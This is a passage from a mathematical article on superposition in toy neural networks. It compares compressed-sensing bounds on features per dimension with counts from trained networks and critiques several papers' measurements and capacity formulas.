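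| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 2.5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face turned by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 2.67 |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. Elhage and colleagues show that the loss on inputs with one active feature leads to a similar problem, with interference between features in place of repulsion between electrons.

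Some solutions of the Thomson problem split into smaller shapes, and their features have the fractions of those shapes. Five electrons on an ordinary sphere form a triangular bipyramid, with three points in a triangle around the equator and one at each pole. Elhage and colleagues observed Dᵢ = 2/3 for the three features in the triangle and 1/2 for the two at the poles, rather than the 3/5 each would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. The triangle and the pair of poles lie in perpendicular subspaces, so features in one don't interfere with features in the other.

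Ivanov and colleagues derive this splitting from the bound. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is an equality only when Wᵢ is an eigenvector of F, so that FWᵢ = λWᵢ for some number λ. If the dimensionalities add up to exactly m, this must hold for every feature. Eigenvectors with different values of λ are perpendicular, so the features fall into groups that cannot interfere with each other. When a group of N features of equal length fills d dimensions, each feature has Dᵢ = d/N, which gives all the fractions in the table. The derivation doesn't explain why training uses nearly the whole capacity. Ivanov and colleagues observe this in the toy networks and assume it. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry was probably at least partly specific to their toy model.

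### Later measurements

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, propose interpreting language models from the signs of their hidden values. As a test case, they retrained the toy network in five configurations, with one random seed. In the table, R² is the share of the represented features' variance, weighted by importance, that the network's own decoder explains.

| n | m | p | Features represented | Features / m | Average of 1/Dᵢ | Σ Dᵢ | R² |
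|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.05 | 16 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.00 | 0.856 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.02 | 16 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.00 | 0.905 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 17 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.99 | 0.902 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 41 | 2.05 | 2.2 | 19.92 | 0.975 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.02 | 46 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 19.88 | 0.983 |

Nalagatla and colleagues report 3.2 to 4.1 features per dimension at m = 5 and 2.2 to 2.5 at m = 20. These are averages of 1/Dᵢ, which are larger than the number of features divided by m when features share the dimensions unequally, because a few features with small Dᵢ raise the average a lot. Dividing the number of represented features by m gives 3.2 to 3.4 at m = 5 and 2.05 to 2.3 at m = 20.

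In the first two rows, the network stores 16 features in five dimensions, and the average absolute cosine between their directions is 0.333. Both numbers fit a known symmetric arrangement, in which the directions point from the centre of a five-dimensional cube to every second corner. Each direction then has cosine 1/5 with ten others and −3/5 with the remaining five, so the average absolute cosine is 1/3 and every Dᵢ is 5/16, or 0.3125.

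The wider networks store fewer features per dimension than the narrow ones at the same p, which seems to conflict with the finding that doubling m doubles the number of features. Four perpendicular copies of the arrangement with 16 features would put 64 features into 20 dimensions. With p = 0.05, n = 100 and equally important features, the network that stores 41 features leaves about 41 × 0.025 + 59 = 60 units unexplained, where one unit is the variance of one feature. Four copies would leave about 64 × 0.144 + 36 = 45, so training missed a better solution if the features were equally important. If their importance was instead steeply unequal, storing fewer features more accurately could be worthwhile.

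Training sometimes misses better solutions in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving from one geometric arrangement to another. They had to train each network with two hidden dimensions several times and keep the run with the lowest loss to get clean results. Stopping too early can also distort the count. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions had enough room for each feature to have its own dimension. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features still shared dimensions at p = 0.05, and about 82% at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps, none did. A rare feature appears in few training batches, so the network learns its direction slowly.

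For the run with 160 features in 20 dimensions at p = 0.01, the same work reports a dimensionality of about 0.08 for every feature, below the 0.1 threshold it uses to flag features that may have been dropped. That rule alone would flag all 160 features, but their squared lengths of about 1.40 show that the network dropped none of them. The work describes this as a regime of "diffuse sharing".

The value 0.08 is too low because the paper's formula uses Wᵢ in the denominator where Elhage and colleagues use Ŵᵢ. Multiplying by ‖Wᵢ‖² corrects this and gives about 0.11. The highest average the bound allows is 20/160 = 0.125, so the features use most of the available capacity. A fixed threshold of 0.1 is still a bad test for dropped features, because the average Dᵢ must be below 0.1 in any network that stores more than ten features per dimension.

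Leaving out the normalisation has a larger effect when features are dense. At p = 1 and p = 0.7, the work classifies all 160 features as having a dedicated dimension because their values are above 0.9. True dimensionalities that high would add up to more than 144, but the network has only 20 dimensions. When WᵀW is a projection, the uncorrected formula gives exactly 1 for every feature, even if each ‖Wᵢ‖² is only 0.125.

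These results still help locate the end of the first plateau. If the uncorrected value is above 0.9 for every feature, ‖W‖²_F / m must be below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. This was the case at p = 0.7 for the networks with 80 and 160 features, so they stored no more than about one feature per dimension. At p = 0.4 only about half of the features were above 0.9, and at p = 0.2 none were. This pattern is consistent with the estimate that antipodal pairs take over at about p = 0.57.

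### Counting without knowing the features

All of these counts need the matrix W, with one column per known feature. In a real network, nobody has this matrix. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the count from hidden activations instead. They train a sparse autoencoder on the activations, which represents each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For each dictionary entry i, they compute qᵢ, its share of the total activation of all entries over a sample of inputs. The effective number of features is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of these shares:

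F = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ)

Dividing F by m gives the number of features per dimension. (This F is a number, unrelated to the matrix F in the proof.) If five dictionary entries are equally active, F is 5, so a layer with two dimensions has 2.5 features per dimension. In toy networks, where the true features are available for comparison, the method's count has a correlation of 0.94 with the reference count. Bereska and colleagues use the Frobenius count as their weight-based baseline, although they note that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes it.

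A correlation of 0.94 means the two counts rise and fall together, but they can still differ in size. The entropy also gives less weight to features that are rarely or weakly active. If one entry has 90% of the total activation and another has 10%, F is 1.38, even if the network stores both features perfectly. The result also depends on the sparse autoencoder finding the right features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested sparse autoencoders on a toy network that represented 22 features well. Even in a well-trained autoencoder, two of the 22 features had a closely matching dictionary entry that never became active when the feature was present. The network stores such a feature, but its matching entry adds nothing to the entropy count.

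### Counting accurate readouts

The Frobenius norm, the participation ratio and the dimensionalities are computed only from W, not from the firing probability, the bias or the decoder, so a network can score highly on all three without being able to reconstruct its features.

The three counts don't determine whether a network's features can be recovered. For example, for 400 random directions of length 1 in 30 dimensions, without any training, the Frobenius count and the participation ratio both give 400 features, or 13.3 per dimension, and the dimensionalities add up to about 28 of the possible 30. Each Dᵢ is about 0.07, so a linear readout along a feature's own direction explains only 7% of its variance. The counts are the same however sparse the features are, but a better decoder can recover the features from the same 30 numbers if they are sparse enough, while no decoder can reconstruct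 them accurately if half of them are active at once.

The definition of superposition by Prieto and colleagues avoids this by requiring a decoder that reads every feature with an R² of at least 1 − ε. Shi and colleagues turn this definition into a measure called the packing degree, which is the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder of a stated type can read within the tolerance ε, divided by m. Features with perpendicular directions don't count towards it, so a network without superposition has a packing degree of zero even if it stores m features perfectly.

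For the antipodal pair of features that are either 0 or 1, the ReLU decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the firing probability. With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, this decoder reads both features when p is at most 0.0476, so its packing degree is 2. At p = 0.05, R² is slightly too low, and the packing degree is zero. For linear decoders, the packing degree is zero at every firing probability, because their R² is only 1/2. W is the same in all these cases, so the other counts don't change.

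In the trained networks of Nalagatla and colleagues, the number of stored features also depends on the tolerance. With 16 features in five dimensions, Dᵢ is about 0.31, and the network's own ReLU decoder reaches an average R² of 0.856 at p = 0.05. If all 16 features are near this average, the network stores 3.2 features per dimension at a tolerance of 0.2 and none at a tolerance of 0.1. They also tested whether a feature's activity can be detected from the projection of h onto its direction. They counted a feature as detected if inputs with the feature had a higher projection than inputs without it in more than 70% of random pairs. In the network with n = 100 and m = 5, two of the 17 represented features failed even this test.

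For the network with 160 features in 20 dimensions, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports a reconstruction loss of 0.136 and calls it low. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors over all features, as the paper defines it, always predicting each feature's mean would give a loss of 160 × (p/3 − p²/4), or 0.53 at p = 0.01. The network would then leave about a quarter of the variance unexplained, for an average R² of about 0.74. If it reconstructs all features equally well, as their nearly identical dimensionalities suggest, it stores 8 features per dimension at a tolerance of 0.3 but none at 0.2.

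## Putting the bound and the trained count on one scale

Elhage and colleagues connect the compressed-sensing bound with the trained counts by treating the lower bound on the hidden dimension m as an upper limit on superposition in the toy network. The conversion is easy, but the limit may not apply to trained weights, which often violate the conditions it depends on.

### From active features to firing probabilities

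Suppose that recovery needs m = C k ln(n/k) dimensions, where the constant C depends on the decoder and the guarantee. Replacing k with its average, pn, gives

m = C n p ln(1/p), and so n/m = 1 / (C p ln(1/p)).

The number of features per dimension depends on p but not on n, so at a fixed p, a layer twice as wide holds twice as many features. The factor ln(1/p) is the information gained from learning that a particular feature fired.

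If k is fixed, the original formula m = C k ln(n/k) gives n = k e^(m/(Ck)), so the number of features grows exponentially with m. This growth requires each feature to fire less often as n increases. With C = 1 and k = 50, 265 dimensions are enough for 10,000 features and 530 are enough for two million, but p has to fall from 0.005 to 0.000025. If p stays at 0.005, 530 dimensions hold only 20,000 features, of which 100 are active on average.

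The steep rise in capacity as p falls is real for strong decoders, because Gaussian matrices with ℓ1 minimisation reach the bound up to a constant factor. Elhage and colleagues had hoped the rise was an artifact of the proofs, since superposition makes networks harder to interpret.

The conversion has two weak points at the sizes of toy experiments. First, k varies from input to input. With n = 400 and p = 0.01, an average of 4 features are active, but about one input in twenty has 8 or more. This relative variation shrinks as n grows. Second, the formula fails for dense features. The value of 1/(p ln(1/p)) falls to its minimum of 2.72 at p = 0.37 and then rises without limit as p approaches 1, although features that are always active need one dimension each. The form C₁ k ln(en/k), which Foucart and colleagues use, avoids this problem.

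Some guarantees contain ln(n) instead of ln(n/k). Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves that on the order of k ln(n) dimensions are enough for linear readouts to work with high probability on a given set of active features. This allows about 1/(C p ln n) features per dimension, which falls slowly as n grows. With p = 0.005 and C = 1, the limit is 21.7 features per dimension at n = 10,000 and 12.4 at n = 10 million.

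### The theorem behind the upper limit

In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues state a theorem about a slightly more general network, T(x) = ReLU(W₂W₁x − b), in which the two weight matrices may differ. It has two premises:

- The network reconstructs all x with an error ‖T(x) − x‖ of at most ε, for a sufficiently small ε.
- W₁ has the restricted isometry property of order k, so it roughly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector.

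The conclusion is that m must be at least of order k log(n/k). The proof turns the network into a compressed-sensing decoder and then applies the lower bound of Do Ba and colleagues. The network's output is close to x but may have small nonzero values where x is zero, so a lemma adds a denoising procedure:

1. Compute x̃ = ReLU(W₂h − b) from the readings h = W₁x, as the network does.
2. Keep the k largest entries of x̃ and set the others to zero.
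3. Among the vectors that are nonzero only in those k positions and that match the readings exactly, take the one closest to the result of step 2.

If step 2 finds the right positions, step 3 returns x exactly, because the restricted isometry property makes any k columns of W₁ linearly independent. Step 2 works when ε is small compared with the smallest active entry of x. (The lemma refers to the (k + 1)th largest entry, but this is zero when x is k-sparse.)

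The first premise only makes sense for k-sparse, non-negative inputs of limited size, not for all x. The ReLU never returns a negative number, so an input with a large negative entry always produces a large error. Requiring x to be non-negative isn't enough, because W₁ has fewer rows than columns and so gives the same readings for some non-negative inputs that are arbitrarily far apart.

Once the premise covers only exactly sparse inputs, the lemma no longer implies the bound. The proof by Do Ba and colleagues needs inputs with small tails. Without tails, 2k measurements can be enough, so accurately reconstructing every exactly sparse input doesn't require the logarithm in m.

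The logarithm does follow from the second premise without any help from the first. Take the large set Y of well-separated words from the packing proof, but with k/2 ones in each word instead of k. The difference between any two words is then k-sparse, so W₁ roughly preserves its length. Each word has length √(k/2), and any two are at least √(k/2) apart. Their readings must therefore lie in a ball of radius √((1 + δ)k/2) and be at least √((1 − δ)k/2) apart. An m-dimensional ball has room for at most

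(1 + 2√((1 + δ)/(1 − δ)))ᵐ

such points. Since the logarithm of the size of Y is of order k log(n/k), m must be of that order too. The theorem's conclusion is therefore correct for any matrix with the restricted isometry property and a constant δ below 1, however well or badly the network reconstructs its inputs.

### Why trained weights break the premises

A trained toy network often lacks the restricted isometry property. If it has dropped feature i, then Wᵢ = 0, and an input in which only feature i is active gives readings of zero. The property then fails even for k = 1. Applying the theorem only to the columns of stored features, with the number of stored features in place of n, easily excludes the dropped ones.

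Antipodal pairs are harder to deal with because the property fails for k = 2. If Wᵢ = −Wⱼ, the input in which both features equal 1 gives readings of zero. In a triangle, the three features cancel when they are equally active. In a pentagon, a feature with value 1 cancels with the two furthest from it when each has value 0.618. These inputs are non-negative and can occur in training.

If a group of more than d features fills d dimensions, any d + 1 of its columns are linearly dependent, so the property fails for k = d + 1. The groups that Elhage and colleagues identified fill one, two or three dimensions. A network of any width built from copies of these groups therefore lacks the property for every k ≥ 4.

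The restricted isometry property is more plausible in wide networks that store all their features as vectors of nearly equal length. Guo and colleagues predict the loss of such networks well by treating the directions almost as random vectors, and random matrices have the property when m is large enough. However, their approximation uses only the average squared overlap between pairs of directions, while the property concerns every set of k columns.

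Training also gives little reason to expect the first premise to hold, because it controls the average error and not the largest one. For an antipodal pair of the toy network's features at p = 0.05, the expected squared error is p²/3, or 0.0008, but the input (1, 1) has a squared error of 2. Even the typical error can be too large for the lemma. If 50 active values are uniform between 0 and 1, the smallest is about 0.02 on average, and ε must be smaller than that. The network with 160 features in 20 dimensions at p = 0.01 has an average squared error of 0.136 per input, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.37.

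The theorem therefore applies to networks in which W preserves the length of every k-sparse vector, and it limits them to at most order 1/(p log(1/p)) features per dimension. The theorem doesn't limit networks that drop features or let some combinations cancel, which toy networks commonly do when this lowers the average error.

### Finding the constant

A comparison at particular densities needs the constant as well as the order of magnitude, and theory supplies both for ℓ1 recovery with a Gaussian matrix. Suppose that x is non-negative and that the decoder picks the vector with the smallest sum among the non-negative vectors that match the readings. It can fail only if W maps to zero some nonzero change to x that neither increases the sum nor makes an inactive entry negative. All the changes that neither increase the sum nor make an inactive entry negative form a cone, meaning that every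 positive multiple of a member is also a member.

*Living on the edge* (2013) measures the size of a cone by its statistical dimension, which for an ordinary subspace is just the dimension. It proves that many optimisation problems with random data switch sharply from failure to success as the number of measurements passes the statistical dimension of the relevant cone. For the cone described above, the switch occurs near

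m/n = min over τ ≥ 0 of { p(1 + τ²) + (1 − p) ∫_τ^∞ (u − τ)² φ(u) du },

where φ is the standard Gaussian density and p = k/n. Each active entry contributes 1 + τ², and each inactive entry contributes the average squared amount by which a standard Gaussian number exceeds τ. Setting the derivative to zero simplifies the minimum to

m/n = p + (1 − p) Q(τ),

where Q(τ) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number exceeds the best τ.

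At p = 0.005, the best τ is 1.947 and Q(τ) is 0.0258, so m/n is 0.0307. Recovering 10,000 features then takes about 307 dimensions, which is 32.6 features per dimension. If active entries could also be negative, the integral would be counted twice and recovery would take about 354 dimensions.

These numbers are for inputs with exactly pn active features. An input with 64 active features instead of 50 needs about 371 dimensions, so a layer that recovers nearly all random inputs of this size holds about 27 features per dimension. This correction disappears as n grows at fixed p.

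The formula also shows that the approximation m ≈ n p ln(1/p) is too low. The true requirement is 1.44 times larger at p = 0.3, 1.11 times larger at p = 0.05 and 1.16 times larger at p = 0.005. The factor approaches 2 as p goes to zero, but it is still only 1.43 when p is one in a million.

### Features per dimension at five densities

The next table compares three theoretical values with counts from trained networks. The column for any decoder gives Wu and Verdú's noiseless limit for random inputs, 1/p. The table also lists n/m beside each trained count. This is the largest value the count could have reached, because a network can't store more features than it receives.

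| p | 1/(p ln(1/p)) | ℓ1 recovery, non-negative entries | Any decoder, exact readings | Trained toy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | About 2, estimated from the loss of antipodal pairs |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 10 | 2.5 of at most 2.5 (n = 5, m = 2) |
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 20 | 2.5 of at most 2.5 (n = 5, m = 2); 3.2 of at most 4 (n = 20, m = 5); 2.05 of at most 5 (n = 100, m = 20) |
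| 0.01 | 21.7 | 19.2 | 100 | 3.4 of at most 20 (n = 100, m = 5); 8 of at most 8 (n = 160, m = 20) |
| 0.005 | 37.7 | 32.6 | 200 | More than 1 at every width tried (n = 10,000) |

The counts for two hidden dimensions are from Elhage and colleagues, and the count at p = 0.005 is from Guo and colleagues. The networks with 20 and 100 features are from Nalagatla and colleagues. The network with 160 features is from *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, and its count of 8 doesn't account for how accurately the decoder reads the features. The comparison is rough because the theoretical values assume large n and several of these networks have only about one active feature per input.

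Three of the trained counts equal their ceilings, so they give only a lower limit on what training can achieve. The experiment by Elhage and colleagues with n = 400 and m = 30 has the same problem. Its ceiling is 400/30 ≈ 13.3 features per dimension, which ℓ1 recovery reaches at p ≈ 0.016. For rarer features, ℓ1 recovery could handle more than 400 features in 30 dimensions, but the experiment has only 400. At p = 0.01, for example, 400 features need only about 21 dimensions.

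Where the trained count is above the ℓ1 curve depends on the plateaus. Antipodal pairs store two features per dimension, and ℓ1 recovery allows two at p ≈ 0.28. If training switches from one feature per dimension to antipodal pairs at about p = 0.57, as the loss calculation with zero bias suggests, the curves cross twice:

- When p is above 0.57, the trained network stores about one feature per dimension, and ℓ1 recovery allows slightly more (1.3 at p = 0.57).
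- When p is between 0.28 and 0.57, the trained network stores about two, and ℓ1 recovery allows fewer (1.6 at p = 0.4).
- When p is below 0.28, ℓ1 recovery allows more than two, and the gap widens quickly as p falls for as long as the network stays on the plateau.

In the middle range, the trained network stores more features only because it doesn't have to recover the whole vector. With 60 features in 30 antipodal pairs at p = 0.4, each pair has both features active with probability 0.16. The chance that this happens in none of the pairs is 0.84³⁰, or about one in 190, so almost every input has some wrong outputs. Training still produces this arrangement because its average loss is lower than that of a network that stores only 30 features.

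Even for rarer features, exact recovery of the whole vector becomes unlikely as the network grows. At p = 0.05, about 93% of inputs cause no collision in a network with 30 antipodal pairs, but only 47% do in a network with 300 pairs. Both networks have the same average error per feature and the same number of features per dimension. At any fixed p, the two criteria therefore give different results in a large enough network.

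When p is small, trained counts are mostly well below the ℓ1 values. The clearest case is the network with n = 100, m = 5 and p = 0.01, which represents 17 features although its ceiling is 100. But it has only five dimensions, and unequal importance may have led it to drop features. Guo and colleagues find that in larger networks with p = 0.005, features per dimension peak near the critical width, above which the network represents every feature. They predict that this width grows as pn log(1/p), so the peak should grow as 1/(p log(1/p)), like the bound, although the constant can differ.

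### Estimating capacity from the bound

Two groups have applied the bound to real networks. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, plot the boundary m = k log(n/k) for the layer widths of several models, including the word-embedding method word2vec, the image and text model CLIP, and the language model LLaMA. They expect sparse coding to recover the features from the activations only when m is above this boundary.

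The plotted formula leaves out the constant factor, which can matter. With 4,096 dimensions and ten million features, it allows about 405 active features per input (using natural logarithms), while the ℓ1 formula for non-negative entries allows only about 290.

This use of the bound is close to its original meaning, because researchers apply the decoder to the activations and don't rely on the network's own readout. But compressed sensing assumes that W is known, and for a real network researchers have to estimate it from the activations. The guarantee also needs a suitable W, which training may not produce. Klindt and colleagues add that ordinary sparse autoencoders, with their one-pass encoders, don't achieve optimal recovery. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) keeps compressed sensing as one of three steps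 for extracting interpretable features.

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, go further and use the formula as the capacity of a trained layer. Knowledge distillation trains a small "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher". They argue that a student with m dimensions can store at most

m / (p ln(1/p))

of the teacher's features, that it keeps the most important ones, and that the importance of the rest sets a minimum loss. This takes C to be exactly 1. Their table of reference values lists a capacity of 1.0 feature per dimension at p = 1, but the formula has no finite value there.

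The paper tested the prediction on toy networks with 10, 20 or 40 features and firing probabilities from 0.2 to 0.01. The predicted and measured minimum losses had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranked the configurations well. The predicted values were less accurate, with a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%, so on average they missed by nearly the full size of the measured loss. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract, which reports a median accuracy above 93%.

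At p = 0.01, the formula gives 21.7 features per dimension, so two dimensions should be enough for all 40 features. The five-dimensional network of Nalagatla and colleagues should, by the same formula, have room for all 100 of its features, but it represented 17.

Sarkar and Deka then applied the formula to Pythia-410M, a language model with 1,024 hidden dimensions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and counted 28,665 dictionary entries in use at layer 12, of which about 218 were active at a time. This makes p = 0.0076, for which the formula gives a capacity of 26.9 features per dimension, so storing every feature would take 1,065 dimensions. They concluded that the teacher is too narrow to store all its features without loss.

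The margin is 4%, and the estimate depends on the constant and the autoencoder. The ℓ1 formula gives 23.6 features per dimension and a width of about 1,217. The autoencoder had only 32,768 entries, so it could not have found many more features. If a larger autoencoder found twice as many features with the same number active, the original formula would require about 151 more dimensions.

To test the predicted losses, they distilled the model into five students with 128 to 1,024 dimensions. The minimum loss fell from 1.320 to 0.586 nats per token as the width increased. A straight-line fit between the predicted and measured losses has an R² of 0.993, but it fits a scale factor and an offset to only five points. A power law in the width, which has three adjustable parameters and doesn't use the capacity formula, fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.998. The experiment supports the prediction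 that wider students have lower loss, but it can't confirm that a dimension holds 27 features.

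## How the decoder changes the number of dimensions needed

The k log(n/k) bound assumes a decoder that can solve an optimisation problem for every input. The toy network uses much less computation, reading its hidden layer with one matrix multiplication, one bias and one ReLU. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that compressed-sensing algorithms are in principle much more powerful. With n = 10,000 features and k = 50 active, ℓ1 minimisation needs about 300 dimensions, while a one-pass decoder needs several thousand to get every feature right.

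### One pass and no corrections

If every column of W has length 1, the dot product of h with the direction of feature i is xᵢ plus the interference from the other active features. The decoder estimates xᵢ from this total alone, so it can't separate xᵢ from the interference. It also computes all n totals at once, so strong evidence that one feature is active doesn't change its estimate of any other.

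The earlier example with readings x₁ + x₃ and x₂ + x₃ shows how a one-pass decoder can fail. Its columns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If only the third feature is active, with value 5, then h = (5, 5). The dot products of h with the three columns are 5, 5 and 10, and dividing each by the squared length of its column gives an estimate of 5 for all three features. Three active features of value 5 would produce (10, 10) instead of (5, 5), but a one-pass decoder doesn't check its estimates against the readings.

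ℓ1 minimisation makes it by considering only vectors that match the readings. Matching pursuit makes it in steps. It picks the feature whose direction fits h best, here the third, and subtracts that feature's contribution from h. Nothing remains, so it leaves the other two features at zero.

### How much interference random directions cause

Suppose that the columns of W are independent random unit vectors. The overlap between two of them is positive or negative with equal probability, so its mean is zero. To find its variance, rotate the space so that Wᵢ lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of Wⱼ. The m squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1 and all have the same average, so the average squared overlap is 1/m. Overlaps with different features are independent, so their variances add. If k other features are active with value 1, the interference on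 one readout has variance

k/m.

For other values, the sum of the squared active values replaces k. The toy network's active inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, so that sum averages k/3.

At n = 10,000, k = 50 and m = 1,000, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.22. A decoder that marks a feature as active when its readout exceeds 0.5 would wrongly mark about 126 of the 9,950 inactive features and would usually miss at most one or two active ones. At m = 307, where ℓ1 minimisation starts to recover non-negative inputs exactly, the standard deviation is 0.40. The same threshold would wrongly mark more than 1,000 inactive features and miss about five active ones.

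Getting every feature right requires a bound on rare, large interference. Vompa proves that the interference on one readout exceeds a tolerance ε with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/(2k)), when the active values are at most 1. The chance that at least one of the n readouts fails is no larger than the sum of their separate chances. Requiring this sum, 2n exp(−mε²/(2k)), to be at most a failure rate η gives

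m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/η).

The width for one-pass decoding scales as k log n. For n = 10,000, k = 50, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.01, it is 400 × ln(2,000,000), or about 5,804 dimensions. The tolerance ε = 0.5 is the largest that lets a threshold separate a feature with value 1 from an inactive one.

The formula somewhat overestimates the width needed. Treating the interference as exactly Gaussian lowers the estimate to about 4,800. Vompa tested this approximation on 40,000 simulated inputs for each combination of settings, with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, and it closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare.

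The number of features and the failure rate have little effect on the width because they appear inside the logarithm. Doubling n to 20,000 adds 277 dimensions. The tolerance matters far more, since halving it to 0.25 quadruples the width to about 23,000, which is more than the original 10,000 features. In Vompa's formula, reserving half the tolerance for noise in the hidden layer also quadruples the width.

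Weak features therefore take more dimensions to detect. If active values can be as low as 0.1, the tolerance has to be 0.05 for one threshold to separate active from inactive features, and the formula then gives 100 times as many dimensions. The toy network's values come arbitrarily close to zero, so it can't detect every active feature this way with fewer dimensions than features. With exact readings, ℓ1 minimisation avoids this problem because its success doesn't depend on how large the active values are.

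### Accuracy on every sparse input

Vompa's guarantee applies to a set of active features fixed before W is drawn at random, so a particular W may still fail on some sets. Averaging over all sets of 50 features shows that at least one matrix fails on no more than 1% of them, but there are about 2⁴⁵⁰ such sets, so 1% is about 2⁴⁴³ sets.

Garg and colleagues ask for no failures at all. They allow the decoder to use a different matrix B from the encoder and require every entry of BᵀWx to be within ε of the corresponding entry of x, for every k-sparse x with values between −1 and 1. They prove that, for a fixed tolerance, a width of order

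k² log n

is sufficient, and that a width of order

(k²/log k) log(n/k)

is necessary when n is large enough compared with k.

The k² requirement comes from inputs whose interference terms all have the same sign. In a random input, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, so k overlaps of typical size 1/√m add up to about √(k/m). An adversary can activate the k features with the largest positive overlaps with one direction, which gives a total of order k/√m. Keeping the total small therefore requires m to grow with k for random inputs and with k² for adversarial ones.

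At 5,804 dimensions, for example, the typical interference on a readout is 0.09. But among 9,999 features with random directions, the 50 that overlap most with a given feature have an average overlap of about 0.038. If those 50 features are active and the given feature is not, its readout is about 1.9, almost twice that of an active feature with no interference.

The proof that k² log n dimensions are enough simply prevents such totals. If no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, then k active features cannot cause an error above ε. Garg and colleagues show that random columns with entries ±1/√m achieve this, with failure rate η, when

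m = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/η)).

For n = 10,000, k = 50, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the bound is 20,000 × 23.03, or about 460,000 dimensions. This is uninformative, because 10,000 dimensions would be enough to give each feature its own. With k = 50, the bound falls below n only when n exceeds about 626,000. With n = 10,000, it does so only for k up to 7.

The lower bound is harder to prove because B can differ from W. Garg and colleagues construct a case where the feature directions are all nearly parallel to one another, and so are the readout directions, yet every feature is readable. The overlap between one feature's readout direction and another feature's storage direction must be small. Their proof of the lower bound uses the n × n matrix C = BᵀW, whose entry Cᵢⱼ is the response of readout i to feature j.

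1. C has rank at most m, because everything passes through m dimensions. A theorem of Noga Alon shows that a matrix with ones on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, every group of n/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair with a response above ε/k.
2. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, converts this into a count. If every group of that size contains such a pair, there must be so many pairs that one readout responds this strongly to at least 2k other features.
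3. At least k of those responses have the same sign. Activating exactly those features produces an error above ε.

Alon's theorem needs large groups, which limits where the lower bound applies. The paper requires ε > k^(3/2)√5/√n. At n = 10,000 and k = 50, the right side is 7.9, so no useful tolerance satisfies the condition. A tolerance of 0.5 at the same k would require more than 2.5 million features. Shi and colleagues state the result only for k up to order log n.

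Adding a bias and a ReLU to the decoder doesn't change the growth rate of the number of dimensions needed. If an increasing activation function gives a positive output exactly when a feature is active, then the linear readout before it must already be higher for every input with the feature than for every input without it, so a plain threshold on the readout would also work. Garg and colleagues conclude that the same lower bound covers such decoders on inputs of zeros and ones. They state this for k < √n, which includes our example, but their proof reuses groups of n/(4k + 1) features and so requires k²(4k + 1) < n, or more than 502,500 features at k = 50.

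This doesn't conflict with the ReLU storing two features in one dimension, because that lowered only the average error. Under a worst-case guarantee for k = 2, a collision between the two features would be a failure, however rare.

A cruder argument gives a usable minimum at n = 10,000. Scale each readout so that its response to its own feature is 1, and consider the 49 strongest responses of readout i to other features. Let the positive ones sum to P and the negative ones to −N. Activating the positive group without feature i raises the readout to P, and activating the negative group together with feature i lowers it to 1 − N. A threshold can separate these cases only if P + N is below 1. The squared entries in each row of C, including the diagonal, then sum to at most 1 + 9,999/49², or 5.16. The squared entries of a matrix with n ones on its diagonal and rank m sum to at least n²/m. So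 any one-pass decoder that identifies the active features in every 50-sparse input of zeros and ones needs m to be at least 10,000/5.16, or about 1,937.

### When a fixed set of directions stops working

In practice W is given, and the question is how many active features a single thresholding step can handle. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an exact condition for the toy network's decoder, where inputs are zeros and ones and the decoder is correct if it finds the right set of active features. For each feature, take the k largest positive overlaps with other directions and the k − 1 most negative ones. Some bias makes the decoder correct on every input with at most k active features if and only if, for every feature, the absolute values of these overlaps add up to less than the feature's squared length. As above, this is because positive overlaps can raise the output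 for an inactive feature and negative ones can lower it for an active feature.

Anyone with the matrix WᵀW can check this condition by sorting its rows, whereas the corresponding condition for ℓ1 minimisation is hard to verify. It is easy to apply to the shapes that toy networks learn:

| Arrangement | Overlaps with the other directions | Largest k that one thresholding step always handles |
|---|---|---|
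| Tetrahedron | −1/3 (three times) | 3 |
| Triangle | −1/2 (twice) | 2 |
| Antipodal pair | −1 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 0.309 (twice), −0.809 (twice) | 1 |
| 16 features in five dimensions | 1/5 (ten times), −3/5 (five times) | 1 |

In the last row, two active features already bring the total to 1/5 + 1/5 + 3/5 = 1, which is just too much. The network that learned this arrangement does well on average only because its inputs rarely activate several of the 16 features together.

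Among larger arrangements, the natural candidates are equiangular tight frames, in which every pair of directions has the same absolute overlap μ and that overlap is as small as possible:

μ = √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))).

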